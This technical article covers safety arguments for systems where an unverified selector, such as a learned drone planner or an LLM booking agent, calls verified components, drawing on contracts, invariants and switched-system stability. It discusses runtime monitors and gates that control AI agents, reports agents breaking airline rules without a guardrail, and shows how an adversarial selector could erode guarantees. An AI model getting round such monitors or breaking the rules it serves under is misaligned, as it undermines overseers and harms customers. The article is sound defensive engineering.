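# Safety arguments for verified components chosen by an unverified controller

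## The problem: trusted parts, untrusted choice

Many automated systems use an unverified decision-maker to choose which verified software components run, when they run and with what inputs. The components may be flight controllers, payment functions or database queries. The decision-maker is now often a trained neural network, whose behaviour nobody can describe in full or prove correct. Control engineers study this arrangement under the name "runtime assurance". Verifying the components usually establishes less about the safety of the whole system than the word "verified" suggests.

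The problem does not depend on machine learning. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) gives two examples. In the first, a patient recovering from surgery presses a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump. Engineers can verify the pump but not the patient, and the combination must still be safe. In the second, an aircraft's autopilot is certified to Level A, the highest level for aviation software, but takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to be certified above Level C.

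Designs that protect a system from its own unverified controller go back to the mid-1990s. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture, which is roughly an unverified controller with a verified backup. They meant it to let factories install new control software without stopping the line. Since about 2025 the unverified part has often been a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of that newer work, found 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to specify, verify and enforce what such models plan to do.

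### Two examples and their vocabulary

A drone might have a library of verified flight controllers and a learned planner that switches among them, for example using an aggressive controller to cross a room and a gentle one to hover. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed et al., 2026) describes such a system, built in simulation. Its library has 81 controllers, which differ in how strongly they correct errors. A small neural network, trained by trial and error to maximize a reward, picks a controller every tenth of a second.

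One example is an airline booking agent, a language model that serves customers by calling verified tools to look up, cancel or refund reservations. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind on 50 airline tasks from a public benchmark. The agents had to follow the airline's rules. For instance, they were allowed to cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer had not already flown any part of it.

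The planner and the language model are *selectors*, the unverified parts that decide which verified part runs, when, and with what inputs. The controllers and tools are *components*, the verified parts that a selector can call. The *routing point* is where the selector's choice takes effect. A *trace* is the ordered record of calls or states in one run. For example, a short trace for the booking agent might be "look up reservation, check flown status, cancel". A *specification* is a written condition that the whole system's behaviour must satisfy, in practice nearly always a condition on traces.

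### What "verified" means

Calling a component verified means claiming that someone has a proof, or good test results, showing that it meets its specification. The claim assumes a model of the world and a condition on how the caller uses the component. The specification can be wrong, the model inaccurate, or the condition violated even when the proof is correct.

For the drone, Tsai and colleagues prove only that the tracking error, the gap between the drone's actual motion and its reference path, stays within set bounds. The proof would still hold if the reference path led into a wall. It assumes that the mathematical model matches the aircraft exactly, that the motors never reach their limits, that the sensors report without delay, and that the drone starts with a small enough error on a path that changes smoothly enough. In simulation, the certified library tolerated some sensing delay.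 Every flight stayed physically safe with a delay of 60 milliseconds, but none did at 100 milliseconds.

A *contract* is the usual way to write down the condition on a software tool's caller. It states what the tool assumes when called and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. A refund tool might assume a positive amount and a valid reservation number, and guarantee that it pays that amount once. A language model can satisfy this contract and still refund an amount it made up. To prevent this, He et al. add a rule over the whole trace: the amount must derive from the output of an earlier look-up of the same reservation. A proof about the refund tool alone cannot establish this, because the fault lies in the relation between two calls.

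The written rules can be wrong too. He and colleagues drafted theirs with a language model and checked them by hand, clause by clause, against the airline's policy. While auditing their results, they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones. Contracts carry a similar risk, since a contract may misdescribe its tool. Their system aborts the run if a tool's result breaks the tool's stated guarantee, because nobody can then rely on anything derived from the contracts.

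In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) discuss drones and vehicles that contain language models. They argue that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly, and that even a formally verified property of the model is useful in practice only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around it.

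### Safety properties and liveness properties

How much a runtime check can do depends on the kind of specification it has to enforce. The standard division of specifications comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats a property as a set $P$ of permitted runs.

A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks it, a finite piece of the trace already shows the breach, and nothing that comes afterwards can undo it. Formally, for every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ there is a step $i$ such that the first $i$ steps, written $\sigma_i$, have no acceptable continuation:

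$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

"The agent never cancels a reservation that the customer has partly flown" is a safety property. One bad cancellation settles the matter.

A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens. Here no finite trace can ever count as a breach, because the good thing may still be on its way. Every finite trace $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ that puts the run inside $P$:

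$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so engineers can always split a mixed requirement, such as "the customer eventually gets a refund, and never more than the fare", into two parts and argue for each separately.

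Safety and liveness need different kinds of argument. A safety argument usually relies on an *invariant*, a condition on the system's state that, once true, stays true after every permitted step. If the condition holds at the start and rules out the bad thing, the bad thing never happens, however long the system runs. A liveness argument must show progress, typically by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever.

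The technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A drone that never lands violates a liveness property rather than a safety property, but its owner would still call it unsafe because its battery will run out in the air.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why runtime checks favour safety properties. It considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the run so far, not to future steps or alternative runs. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and it cannot allow an unacceptable partial run on the chance that the program will correct it later, because the program may stop at any moment. Any policy that a monitor can enforce under these constraints is a safety property. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block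 every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, after a cancellation, a monitor can block every call by the booking agent except the refund, but the language model may never make that call.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider considers the rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a finite trace can show a breach, but his monitors cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after they stop the program. If the limit is instead a number of execution steps, they can enforce it by stopping the program.

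The two examples differ in whether doing nothing is safe. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a program that does nothing satisfies every safety property. That is more or less true for the booking agent, because a refused call leaves the database as it was. But the drone keeps moving whatever its software does, so stopping its controller in mid-air is itself dangerous.

Real designs therefore need something to happen after a refusal. A *gate* is a trusted check that sits between the selector and the world and admits, changes or refuses what the selector proposes. A *fallback* is a trusted action or controller that takes over when the gate refuses. The booking agent's fallback could simply pass the customer to a member of staff. The drone's fallback must be a flight controller with its own proof, covering every state in which the gate might hand over control.

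Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors which can also suppress and insert program actions can enforce some liveness properties. Such a gate could hold back a cancellation until the matching refund call arrives, then release both. But the gate would then do part of the selector's job, and somebody would have to verify that part too.

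Experiments with language models show the same gap between preventing harm and finishing the work. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studied agents whose tool calls pass through a checker. It found that the checker could intercept forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents then often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative.

### Three strategies for the argument

Engineers in high-hazard industries present this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. The British defence standard quoted in the Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires the argument to concern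 "a given application in a given environment". A component's proof also assumes an environment, which may not match the one in the safety case.

Developers can make a safety case for a system with an unverified selector in three ways: by showing that every possible selection is safe, restricting which selections can take effect, or gathering evidence about the selector itself.

The strongest position is that **every selection is safe**, which would hold even if the selector were random or malicious. Proving it requires an invariant that every component preserves, whatever ran before it and whatever inputs the selector can supply. Testing every sequence is infeasible, because in a ten-second flight the drone's planner makes 100 choices among 81 controllers, which gives about $10^{190}$ possible sequences. Tsai and colleagues instead find a single measure of tracking error that works for the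 whole library. At the edge of the permitted region, none of the 81 controllers lets that measure grow, so no order of switching can carry the drone out. The proof therefore needs only one condition per controller. They also ran 700 simulated flights from starting points at various distances from the edge, some with controllers chosen at random, and every flight stayed inside.

Their planner has little freedom, however, because it chooses a controller but not the path. The booking agent's selector also fills in reservation numbers and amounts, and with ordinary look-up, cancel and refund tools, many possible call sequences end with a cancelled trip that nobody asked to cancel. Proving every selection safe would mean rebuilding the tools so that no sequence of calls could do harm, whatever the inputs, and a useful refund tool probably could not meet that standard.

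**Only some selections take effect.** The selector may propose anything, but a gate decides which proposals to admit. The argument needs a gate that never admits a harmful proposal, a fallback that is safe whenever the gate invokes it, and a *no-bypass rule*, under which the selector can affect the world only through the gate. The advantage, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), is that the safety case is about the gate, so engineers can retrain or replace the selector without repeating the argument.

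Sha gives a small example in which the untrusted part is a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A small verified module lets that program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out first, a slow verified sorting program does the job. The output is correct however badly the fast program behaves. The timer and the slow program also guarantee that an answer arrives, so the fallback here provides liveness as well as safety. Sorting is an unusually favorable example because checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

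For the booking agent, He and colleagues placed a monitor in front of every tool call. With GPT-5.4-mini as the selector and no guardrail, the 50 airline tasks produced 29 rule violations. When the model instead received a plan that a program had checked in advance, there were still 12, because some plans had passed only part of the checking and the model could depart from any of them. With the monitor, there were none. The design should produce this result, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, so it is little evidence about harms the rules leave out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates runtime monitoring as the most mature approach in its field and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but notes that its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead.

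The remaining option is to argue that the selector is good enough, by testing it, measuring how often it chooses badly and showing that the rate is acceptable. This needs test cases that resemble real use, a selector that stays the same after testing, and some reason to think that its failures are not concentrated in untested situations. All three are hard to get for language models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that such agents can fail in open-ended ways that designers cannot list in advance, so testing alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses demand. Even the strongest model that He and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, broke at least one rule in 18% of the airline tasks without a guardrail.

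This evidence is worthless if the selector behaves as badly as it can, whereas a proof about every selection or a sound gate still holds. The evidence is still needed because any claim that the system completes its tasks, beyond what the fallback can achieve alone, depends on the selector. In tests by He and colleagues, none of the four models committed a violation on the airline tasks with the monitor in place, but the share of tasks they completed ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 88% for Opus.

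## Contracts between a component and an unverified caller

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard method for combining contracts, such as the refund tool's, into a conclusion about a whole system. It works well when engineers have verified both sides of every call. When the caller is an unverified selector, there is no proof that it meets the component's assumptions, so the rest of the system has to ensure that they hold.

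### What it means to satisfy a contract

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, give a definition that covers both software and physical machinery. They treat a component $M$ as the set of runs it can produce, and the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ as sets of runs too. The component satisfies the contract $(A, G)$ when

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

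That is, in every run of $M$ where the assumption holds, the guarantee also holds. An equivalent form is $M \subseteq G \cup \neg A$, where $\neg A$ is the set of runs in which the assumption fails. In those runs, the component can do anything without violating its contract. Suppose the refund tool pays the most recent customer in the database when it receives a reservation number that does not exist. It still satisfies its contract, and its correctness proof is still valid.

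The idea of a contract comes from proofs about sequential programs, where a precondition describes the states in which code may start and a postcondition describes what it achieves. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) gives the rule for running one operation after another. The engineer checks that the first operation can start in any state where the whole program can start, that every state it ends in satisfies the second operation's precondition, and that the two effects together give the required result. In a fixed program, each handover between operations needs checking once. If a selector decides the order, any component may follow any component, including itself, so a library of 81 controllers has 6,561 possible handovers.

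Programs that run at the same time need more than preconditions, because one can interfere with another while it runs. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, used a pair of assertions to specify each process in a network where processes communicate only by messages. Jones, who dealt mainly with programs that share memory, added a rely-condition, which describes the interference a program must tolerate, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the interference it may cause. Earlier methods verified each finished program separately and only then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. Jones objected that a failure in this last check could expose a mistaken assumption that people had already built on.

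Contracts later spread to industries in which one company assembles parts from many suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes them as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between those companies, because they make hidden assumptions explicit and make somebody responsible for each one. In all these settings, somebody is responsible for the caller as well as the component, but nobody can yet take that responsibility for a language model.

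### The rule for two components

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the common notation $\langle A\rangle M\langle P\rangle$, which means that any system containing $M$ and satisfying $A$ also satisfies the property $P$. Writing $M_1 \parallel M_2$ for two components running together, the basic rule is

$$\langle A\rangle M_1 \langle P\rangle \;\text{ and }\; \langle \text{true}\rangle M_2 \langle A\rangle \;\Rightarrow\; \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle.$$

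Let $M_1$ be the refund tool, $M_2$ its caller, $P$ the property "no refund exceeds the fare", and $A$ the assumption "every call carries an amount no larger than the fare". If $M_2$ is a conventional billing program that copies the amount from the fare record, an engineer can prove separately that the tool satisfies $P$ for any caller that obeys $A$, and that the billing program obeys $A$. The purpose of the method is to avoid analyzing the two programs together, because the number of joint states grows multiplicatively.

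*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule for communicating programs. Suppose some trace of the combined system breaks $P$. $M_2$'s part of that trace is something $M_2$ can do, so it lies within $A$. But then $M_1$ could produce the same trace with a caller that obeys $A$, which contradicts the first premise.

The same paper proves the converse, that if the combined system satisfies $P$, some assumption $A$ makes the rule work. The proof takes $A$ to be $M_2$ itself. This is valid mathematically but doesn't help with a language model, because $A$ would then be a complete description of everything the model might do.

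Engineers also need to know when they can replace one component with another. In the 2007 model of Benveniste and colleagues, a contract $(A, G)$ refines another contract $(A', G')$ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

$$A \supseteq A' \quad\text{and}\quad G \subseteq G'.$$

If $(A, G)$ refines $(A', G')$, any component that satisfies $(A, G)$ also satisfies $(A', G')$, so the argument about the rest of the system still holds after the replacement. A new refund tool that also accepts foreign currencies could be a refinement. A faster tool that works only for fares under $1,000 is not a refinement, however strong its guarantee, because some existing callers would break its assumption.

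When two components run together, each is part of the other's environment, so one component's guarantee can supply some of what the other assumes. Benveniste and colleagues first widen each guarantee to include all the runs outside its assumption, which does not affect which components satisfy the contract. The combined contract is then

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2).$$

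This $A$ is the weakest condition that, together with the two guarantees, implies both assumptions. The environment therefore has to ensure only the parts of the assumptions that the components do not guarantee for each other.

### Circular arguments

Two components often rely on each other. In *Open Systems in TLA*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) use two tiny programs to show that reasoning that depends on this mutual reliance is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. One program controls a variable $c$ and the other a variable $d$. Both variables start at 0, and each program repeatedly copies the other's variable into its own.

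The first program satisfies the contract "if $d$ is always 0, then $c$ is always 0", and the second satisfies the same contract with $c$ and $d$ swapped. Combining the two contracts suggests that both variables are always 0, which is true. The first program also satisfies "if $d$ eventually equals 1, then $c$ eventually equals 1", and the second satisfies the swapped version. The same reasoning suggests that both variables eventually equal 1, which is false because both stay at 0.

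The formula for combined contracts shows what goes wrong. Write $C$ for the condition on $c$ and $D$ for the condition on $d$. After widening, the guarantees are $C \cup \neg D$ and $D \cup \neg C$, and their intersection is

$$(C \cap D)\,\cup\,(\neg C \cap \neg D).$$

The two contracts together establish only that both conditions hold or neither does. A sound circular argument needs some further reason to rule out the case where neither holds.

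For safety properties, the reason is induction over time. Abadi and Lamport strengthen each contract so that, for every $n$, if the assumption holds for the first $n$ states, the guarantee holds for the first $n+1$. With $n = 0$ there is nothing to assume, so both guarantees hold in the first state. If both guarantees hold for the first $n$ states, then so do both assumptions, and the guarantees therefore hold for the first $n+1$. By induction, both guarantees hold forever.

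Misra and Chandy had a contract of this one-step-ahead kind in 1981, and Abadi and Lamport credit them with the first theorem they know of that handles circular safety arguments. The extra step matters because, as Abadi and Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), the plain "if $E$, then $M$" form permits a run in which the system breaks its guarantee first and the environment breaks its assumption afterwards.

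This induction fails for liveness because there is no particular step at which "eventually" becomes false. A booking agent might wait for a tool to report that a payment has cleared, while the tool waits for the agent to confirm the payment. Each would respond if the other did, but neither does, and the customer waits forever. Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, gives a rule that works for liveness if, in every run, each cycle of mutual dependence contains at least one requirement that actually holds. Somebody must prove this condition separately. McMillan later introduced a rule for circular reasoning about liveness, according to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015).

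### When nobody has verified the caller

All these rules have a premise about the caller. The basic rule requires every trace of $M_2$ to lie within $A$, and the circular rule requires the caller to keep its own guarantee one step ahead. Nobody has proved either premise for a language model that chooses tools. The only thing known for certain about its calls is that its interface allows them.

The rule still applies, but only if $A$ covers everything that can reach the component. Engineers can weaken $A$ until it holds for every input, check $A$ at each call, or prevent calls that violate $A$.

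Weakening the assumption means rewriting the component so that its guarantee covers bad inputs too. For example, the refund tool could return an error and leave the database unchanged whenever the reservation number is invalid. The new contract refines the old one, so existing arguments still hold. However, somebody must design and verify the behaviour for every bad input. Rewriting also cannot remove some assumptions, because they concern physics. No flight controller can save a drone that is flying towards a wall at full speed and is already a few centimetres away.

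A gate has to check the assumption, and it can only check what it can compute from the information it has. It can look up a reservation number, but it may be unable to tell whether the customer asked for the refund. The assumption can also fail after the check. A precondition concerns the moment when the component starts, whereas Jones's rely-conditions concern what other programs do while it runs. Suppose the refund tool reads the fare and then pays it. If the selector calls another tool that changes the booking between these two steps, the assumption fails even though the initial check passed. The gate must therefore also hold back conflicting calls until the refund tool has finished.

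A monitor can also enforce a contract on the selector. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this for agents that call tools. The guarantee enforced on the agent can then serve as the assumption in the contracts of the tools it calls.

Preventing bad calls requires an interface in which the selector cannot express them. For example, the language model could choose from a numbered list of the customer's own bookings instead of typing a reservation number. No invalid reservation number could then reach the tool. However, the program that builds the list becomes part of the trusted system, and the model can still choose the wrong booking.

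### One invariant for the whole library

When every component's assumption is met, each call satisfies its contract, but a long sequence of calls may still be unsafe. The simplest sufficient condition for the whole sequence to be safe is a single invariant that every component preserves.

Let $I$ be a set of states, all of which the specification allows, and let $E_c$ be the set of states in which component $c$ can run. Suppose that:

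1. The system starts in a state in $I$.
2. Whenever a component $c$ starts in a state in both $I$ and $E_c$, with any input the selector can supply, the system stays in $I$ until that component finishes or the selector replaces it.
3. Nothing changes the state between calls.

Then the system stays in $I$ throughout every run, whatever the selector does.

The proof is by induction on the number of calls. Before the first call, the state is in $I$ by condition 1. Suppose it is still in $I$ after $k$ calls. The selector picks some component that can run in that state, and by condition 2 the state remains in $I$ throughout the call and when it ends. By condition 3, the state is still in $I$ when the next call begins. The proof does not use the selector's reasons for its choice, so it covers even a selector whose choices depend on the whole history. If a component never finishes, the state remains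 in $I$ while the component runs.

A small program in Jones records which items in a fixed collection are equivalent by giving every item a key that equivalent items share. The invariant is that every item has a key. Initialization gives each item one, testing whether two items are equivalent only reads the keys, and declaring two items equivalent changes some keys but leaves every item with one. After initialization, a caller can use these two operations in any order without breaking the invariant. The drone library of Tsai and colleagues is a physical counterpart whose invariant is the bound on tracking error.

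The state can include a record of the past, so the theorem also covers rules about the order of calls. For the booking agent, the state could contain a flag that the look-up tool sets after confirming that the customer has not flown. If the cancellation tool runs only when the flag is set, and anything that could make the flag out of date clears it, "no cancellation without a check" becomes an invariant.

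Condition 2 is the hard part because each component must preserve $I$ from every state in which the selector can start it, including states its designers never expected. Proofs about individual components often rely on narrower assumptions. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) shows how to prove a component's local invariant under an assumption that holds at every step. Its toy example includes a proof that a group of resource managers stays consistent if none of them ever aborts. That proof would no longer apply if a selector could order an abort.

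Nor is it enough for each component to have a safe invariant of its own. Imagine a drone in a corridor with four marks, numbered 0 to 3, and a wall at mark 3. It starts at mark 0 and has two controllers:

| Controller | From mark 0 | From mark 1 | From mark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | moves to 1 | moves to 0 | moves to 3 (the wall) |
| Q | stays at 0 | moves to 2 | moves to 1 |

Controller P keeps the drone within marks 0 and 1 if it starts there. Controller Q keeps it within marks 0, 1 and 2. Each is safe on its own, but the selector can cause a crash by calling P, then Q, then P again. P moves the drone from 0 to 1, Q moves it to 2, and the second call to P, which starts outside the range P's guarantee covers, sends it into the wall.

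This library cannot be proved safe while the selector is unrestricted. P moves the drone from mark 0 to mark 1, Q then moves it to mark 2, and P then moves it to mark 3. Any invariant that both controllers keep and that includes mark 0 must therefore include marks 1, 2 and 3. The remedy is to restrict the selector. If a gate permits P only at marks 0 and 1, both controllers keep the drone within marks 0, 1 and 2, and the theorem applies.

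### Chaining components that sometimes fail

The theorem above requires components that never break the invariant, but learned components usually succeed only with some probability. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extends the contract idea to such components. Its components are controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and a "meta-policy" decides which controller runs next. In the main example, each controller crosses one room of a labyrinth and the meta-policy chooses the route. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) presents an earlier version of the framework for the simpler case in which the system always observes its exact state.

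Each component $c$ has a set of entry states $E_c$, a set of exit states $F_c$ and a time limit. Its contract is that, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least $p_c$. The components are *composable* if, for every pair $c$ and $d$,

$$F_c \subseteq E_d \quad\text{or}\quad F_c \cap E_d = \emptyset.$$

The condition requires each exit set to lie wholly inside or wholly outside each entry set. If the exit set of $c$ lay only partly inside the entry set of $d$, whether $d$ could run next would depend on where $c$ had stopped. Under the condition, the same components can run next every time a given component succeeds.

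This lets us replace the labyrinth with a much smaller Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices whose outcomes have known probabilities. Its states are groups of real states from which the same components can run, and its actions are the components. Choosing component $c$ leads with probability $p_c$ to the group containing $c$'s exit states, and otherwise to a permanent failure state.

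The main theorem is that if every component meets its contract, then under any given meta-policy $\mu$,

$$\Pr(\text{real system reaches the goal} \mid \mu) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{model reaches the goal} \mid \mu).$$

Neary and colleagues prove this by matching each successful route through the model with the set of real runs that use the same components in the same order. Each extra component multiplies the probability of that set by at least $p_c$, because the contract holds wherever in its entry set the component starts. Different routes correspond to different real runs, so adding up the routes' probabilities gives the result. The proof does not assume that the components fail independently.

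The theorem requires a mechanism that stops each controller as soon as it reaches an exit state, and the paper assumes that one exists. The model also treats running out of time and touching lava as the same failure. A guarantee of 95% success therefore doesn't specify how the other 5% of runs fail, and a real drone would need a fallback for them.

In the first experiment, the labyrinth was a grid with 1,600 states and 12 components, and each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The system had to reach the goal without touching lava with probability at least 0.95. An optimization program worked out how reliable each component had to be, then trained the ones it needed. It began with the shortest route, which went through rooms containing lava. The controller for one of these rooms needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 in the 500,000 training steps allowed. The program then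 switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five other controllers at 0.99 each, which gives $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$, slightly above the required 0.95.

The whole process took fewer than two million training steps, compared with about thirty million for a single network trained on the entire labyrinth. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair because only their system knew the entry and exit states in advance. In a continuous version, which involves rolling a ball through a simulated labyrinth, their system met the target after 450,000 steps, while the single network had not met it after 13 million.

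They also rearranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths. By the fourth, the system could assemble a route entirely from controllers it had already trained, which is the kind of reuse that contracts are meant to allow. Without taking any steps in that labyrinth, it predicted that the route would meet the 0.95 target.

However, the guarantees in these experiments are weaker than the theorem's. The theorem needs a lower bound on success from *every* entry state, but the grid experiment estimated each rate from 300 trials at randomly chosen entry states. A component could therefore have a high average success rate and still do badly from some entry states. The average is also imprecise, because 300 trials estimate a rate near 0.98 only to within a percentage point or two. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, particularly in the continuous labyrinth, where each component has infinitely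 many entry states. Still, in the grid experiment, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole system.

Small errors in these estimates matter because failures accumulate. Three components that each succeed with probability 0.98 give only

$$0.98^3 \approx 0.941,$$

which misses a target of 0.95. To meet it, each must reach $0.95^{1/3} \approx 0.983$.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes similar arithmetic for language-model agents. One layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules, another checks that the system is certified for its surroundings, and the last controls the physical action. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier layers having succeeded. If engineers know only the overall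 probability for each layer, they can use a cruder lower bound, which for three layers at 0.98 is $3 \times 0.98 - 2 = 0.94$. The paper leaves open how to estimate such probabilities from runs that are not independent.

### The same library with an arbitrary selector

In the work of Neary and colleagues, the verified argument includes the meta-policy, which a planning algorithm computes from the model. The 0.95 guarantee applies only to that meta-policy, so it would not automatically hold if a language model chose the rooms instead. This is true even if a trusted program ensured that the language model picked only components whose entry sets contain the current state.

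The inequality still holds for whatever the selector does, but the right-hand side may now be very small. If nothing is known about the selector, the guarantee falls to that of the worst policy the library permits:

$$\min_{\mu}\; \Pr(\text{model reaches the goal} \mid \mu).$$

This minimum is easy to find because each component in the model leads either to one successor or to failure. If the selector can loop or reach a dead end, the guarantee of reaching the goal is zero. For example, it could alternate between two rooms until a component fails, or forever if none does. Otherwise, provided that the selector always picks something, the guarantee is the smallest product of the $p_c$ along any permitted route. In the first labyrinth, a selector that always chose the lava room, with its success rate of 0.88, would lower the guarantee to at most 0.88, even though a better route was available.

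Avoiding failure is a more modest aim than reaching the goal, but it also becomes harder as the run gets longer. If each call fails with probability 2%, the chance of getting through $k$ calls without a failure is $0.98^k$, which falls below one half at 35 calls. An adversarial selector does not need to find a dangerous component, because it can keep making ordinary calls until one fails.

Designers can restore a useful guarantee by limiting the selector. If a trusted counter stops the run after $N$ calls, the probability of a component failure is at most $N$ times the failure rate per call, whichever components the selector picks. At 2% per call, a 95% guarantee allows only two calls. Designers can also remove components that return the system to earlier states, so that every permitted route is short. Both measures depend on failure rates that hold from every entry state, but a selector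 may steer the system towards states that testing missed.

The drone planner makes 100 choices per flight, so a 95% chance of no failure during a flight would require each choice to fail no more than about once in 1,950 times. A shared invariant avoids the need for such a limit, because if no permitted call can break it, it holds after any number of permitted calls.

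## Why switching between stable controllers can be unstable

A gate that checks the state each controller starts from would prevent the crash in the corridor example. But switching can cause failures even when every controller's guarantee covers every starting state, and the gate would then allow every switch.

*Polynomial Norms* (2017), a mathematics paper, contains a very small example. The state is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, which could be a drone's errors in two directions, and the aim is to bring both to zero. At each time step, one of two controllers multiplies the state by its matrix:

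$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first controller turns $(x,y)$ into $(2y,0)$, and the second turns it into $(0,2x)$. Either one, run twice in a row, brings any state to exactly zero. For instance, the second takes $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and then to $(0,0)$. Control engineers call a controller *stable* if, as long as it keeps running, the state approaches zero from any start. Both controllers pass easily. Now suppose the selector alternates them:

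| Step | Controller | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | (1, 0) |
| 1 | second | (0, 2) |
| 2 | first | (4, 0) |
| 3 | second | (0, 8) |
| 4 | first | (16, 0) |

The error quadruples every two steps and passes a million after 20. Both stability proofs are correct, but each applies only if its controller keeps running, and this selector always switches one step too early. A test could easily miss the problem, because if the selector starts with the first controller instead of the second, the state $(1,0)$ goes to zero in one step and stays there.

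Switching can also stabilize systems that are unstable individually, as Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) note in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*. Suppose one controller doubles $x$ and sets $y$ to zero at each step, while another doubles $y$ and sets $x$ to zero. Each is unstable alone, but alternating them brings both $x$ and $y$ to zero after two steps.

The *joint spectral radius* is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any switching sequence can produce. A library of linear controllers is stable under every sequence exactly when this number is below 1, and here it is 2. No algorithm can decide for every pair of matrices whether the number is at most 1, so engineers usually look for conditions that are sufficient for stability but not necessary. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) distinguishes stability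 under arbitrary switching, which requires a property that all the controllers share, from stability under certain useful classes of switching sequences, where engineers can limit how often the selector switches.

### One energy measure for every controller

The usual proof that a controller is stable uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure that is zero at the target, grows with distance from it, and falls at every step. For the first controller above, $V_1 = |x| + 3|y|$ works, because one step reduces it to $2|y|$. For the second, $V_2 = 3|x| + |y|$ works for the same reason. But the second controller takes $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, which raises $V_1$ from 1 to 6. Each controller can increase the function used to prove the other stable.

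A *common Lyapunov function* is a single measure $V$ that every controller in the library reduces:

$$V(A_i x) < V(x)\quad\text{for every controller } i \text{ and every } x \neq 0.$$

With such a measure, the order and timing of the switches do not matter, and any region of the form $V \le c$ is a shared invariant of the kind described in the previous section. The two controllers in the example cannot share such a measure, because $V$ would have to fall from $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ to $(4,0)$ and so on, while the state moved further and further from zero.

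A common measure can be hard to find even when one exists. Engineers often try quadratic functions first, because every stable linear controller has its own quadratic measure. *Polynomial Norms* gives a pair of matrices that is stable under every switching sequence but has no common measure of degree 2 or 4, though a computer search found one of degree 6. If a finite library is stable under every sequence, some polynomial yields a common measure, but its degree can be arbitrarily high even when the number of controllers and the size of the state are fixed. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a library is dangerous.

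For some libraries, the search for a common quadratic measure is unnecessary. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, proved that one exists if the matrices satisfy an algebraic condition called solvability. The simplest case is a library of stable controllers whose matrices commute, unlike those in the example. The order in which commuting matrices act doesn't affect the result, so any long sequence can be rearranged to group each controller's steps together.

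### A minimum time between switches

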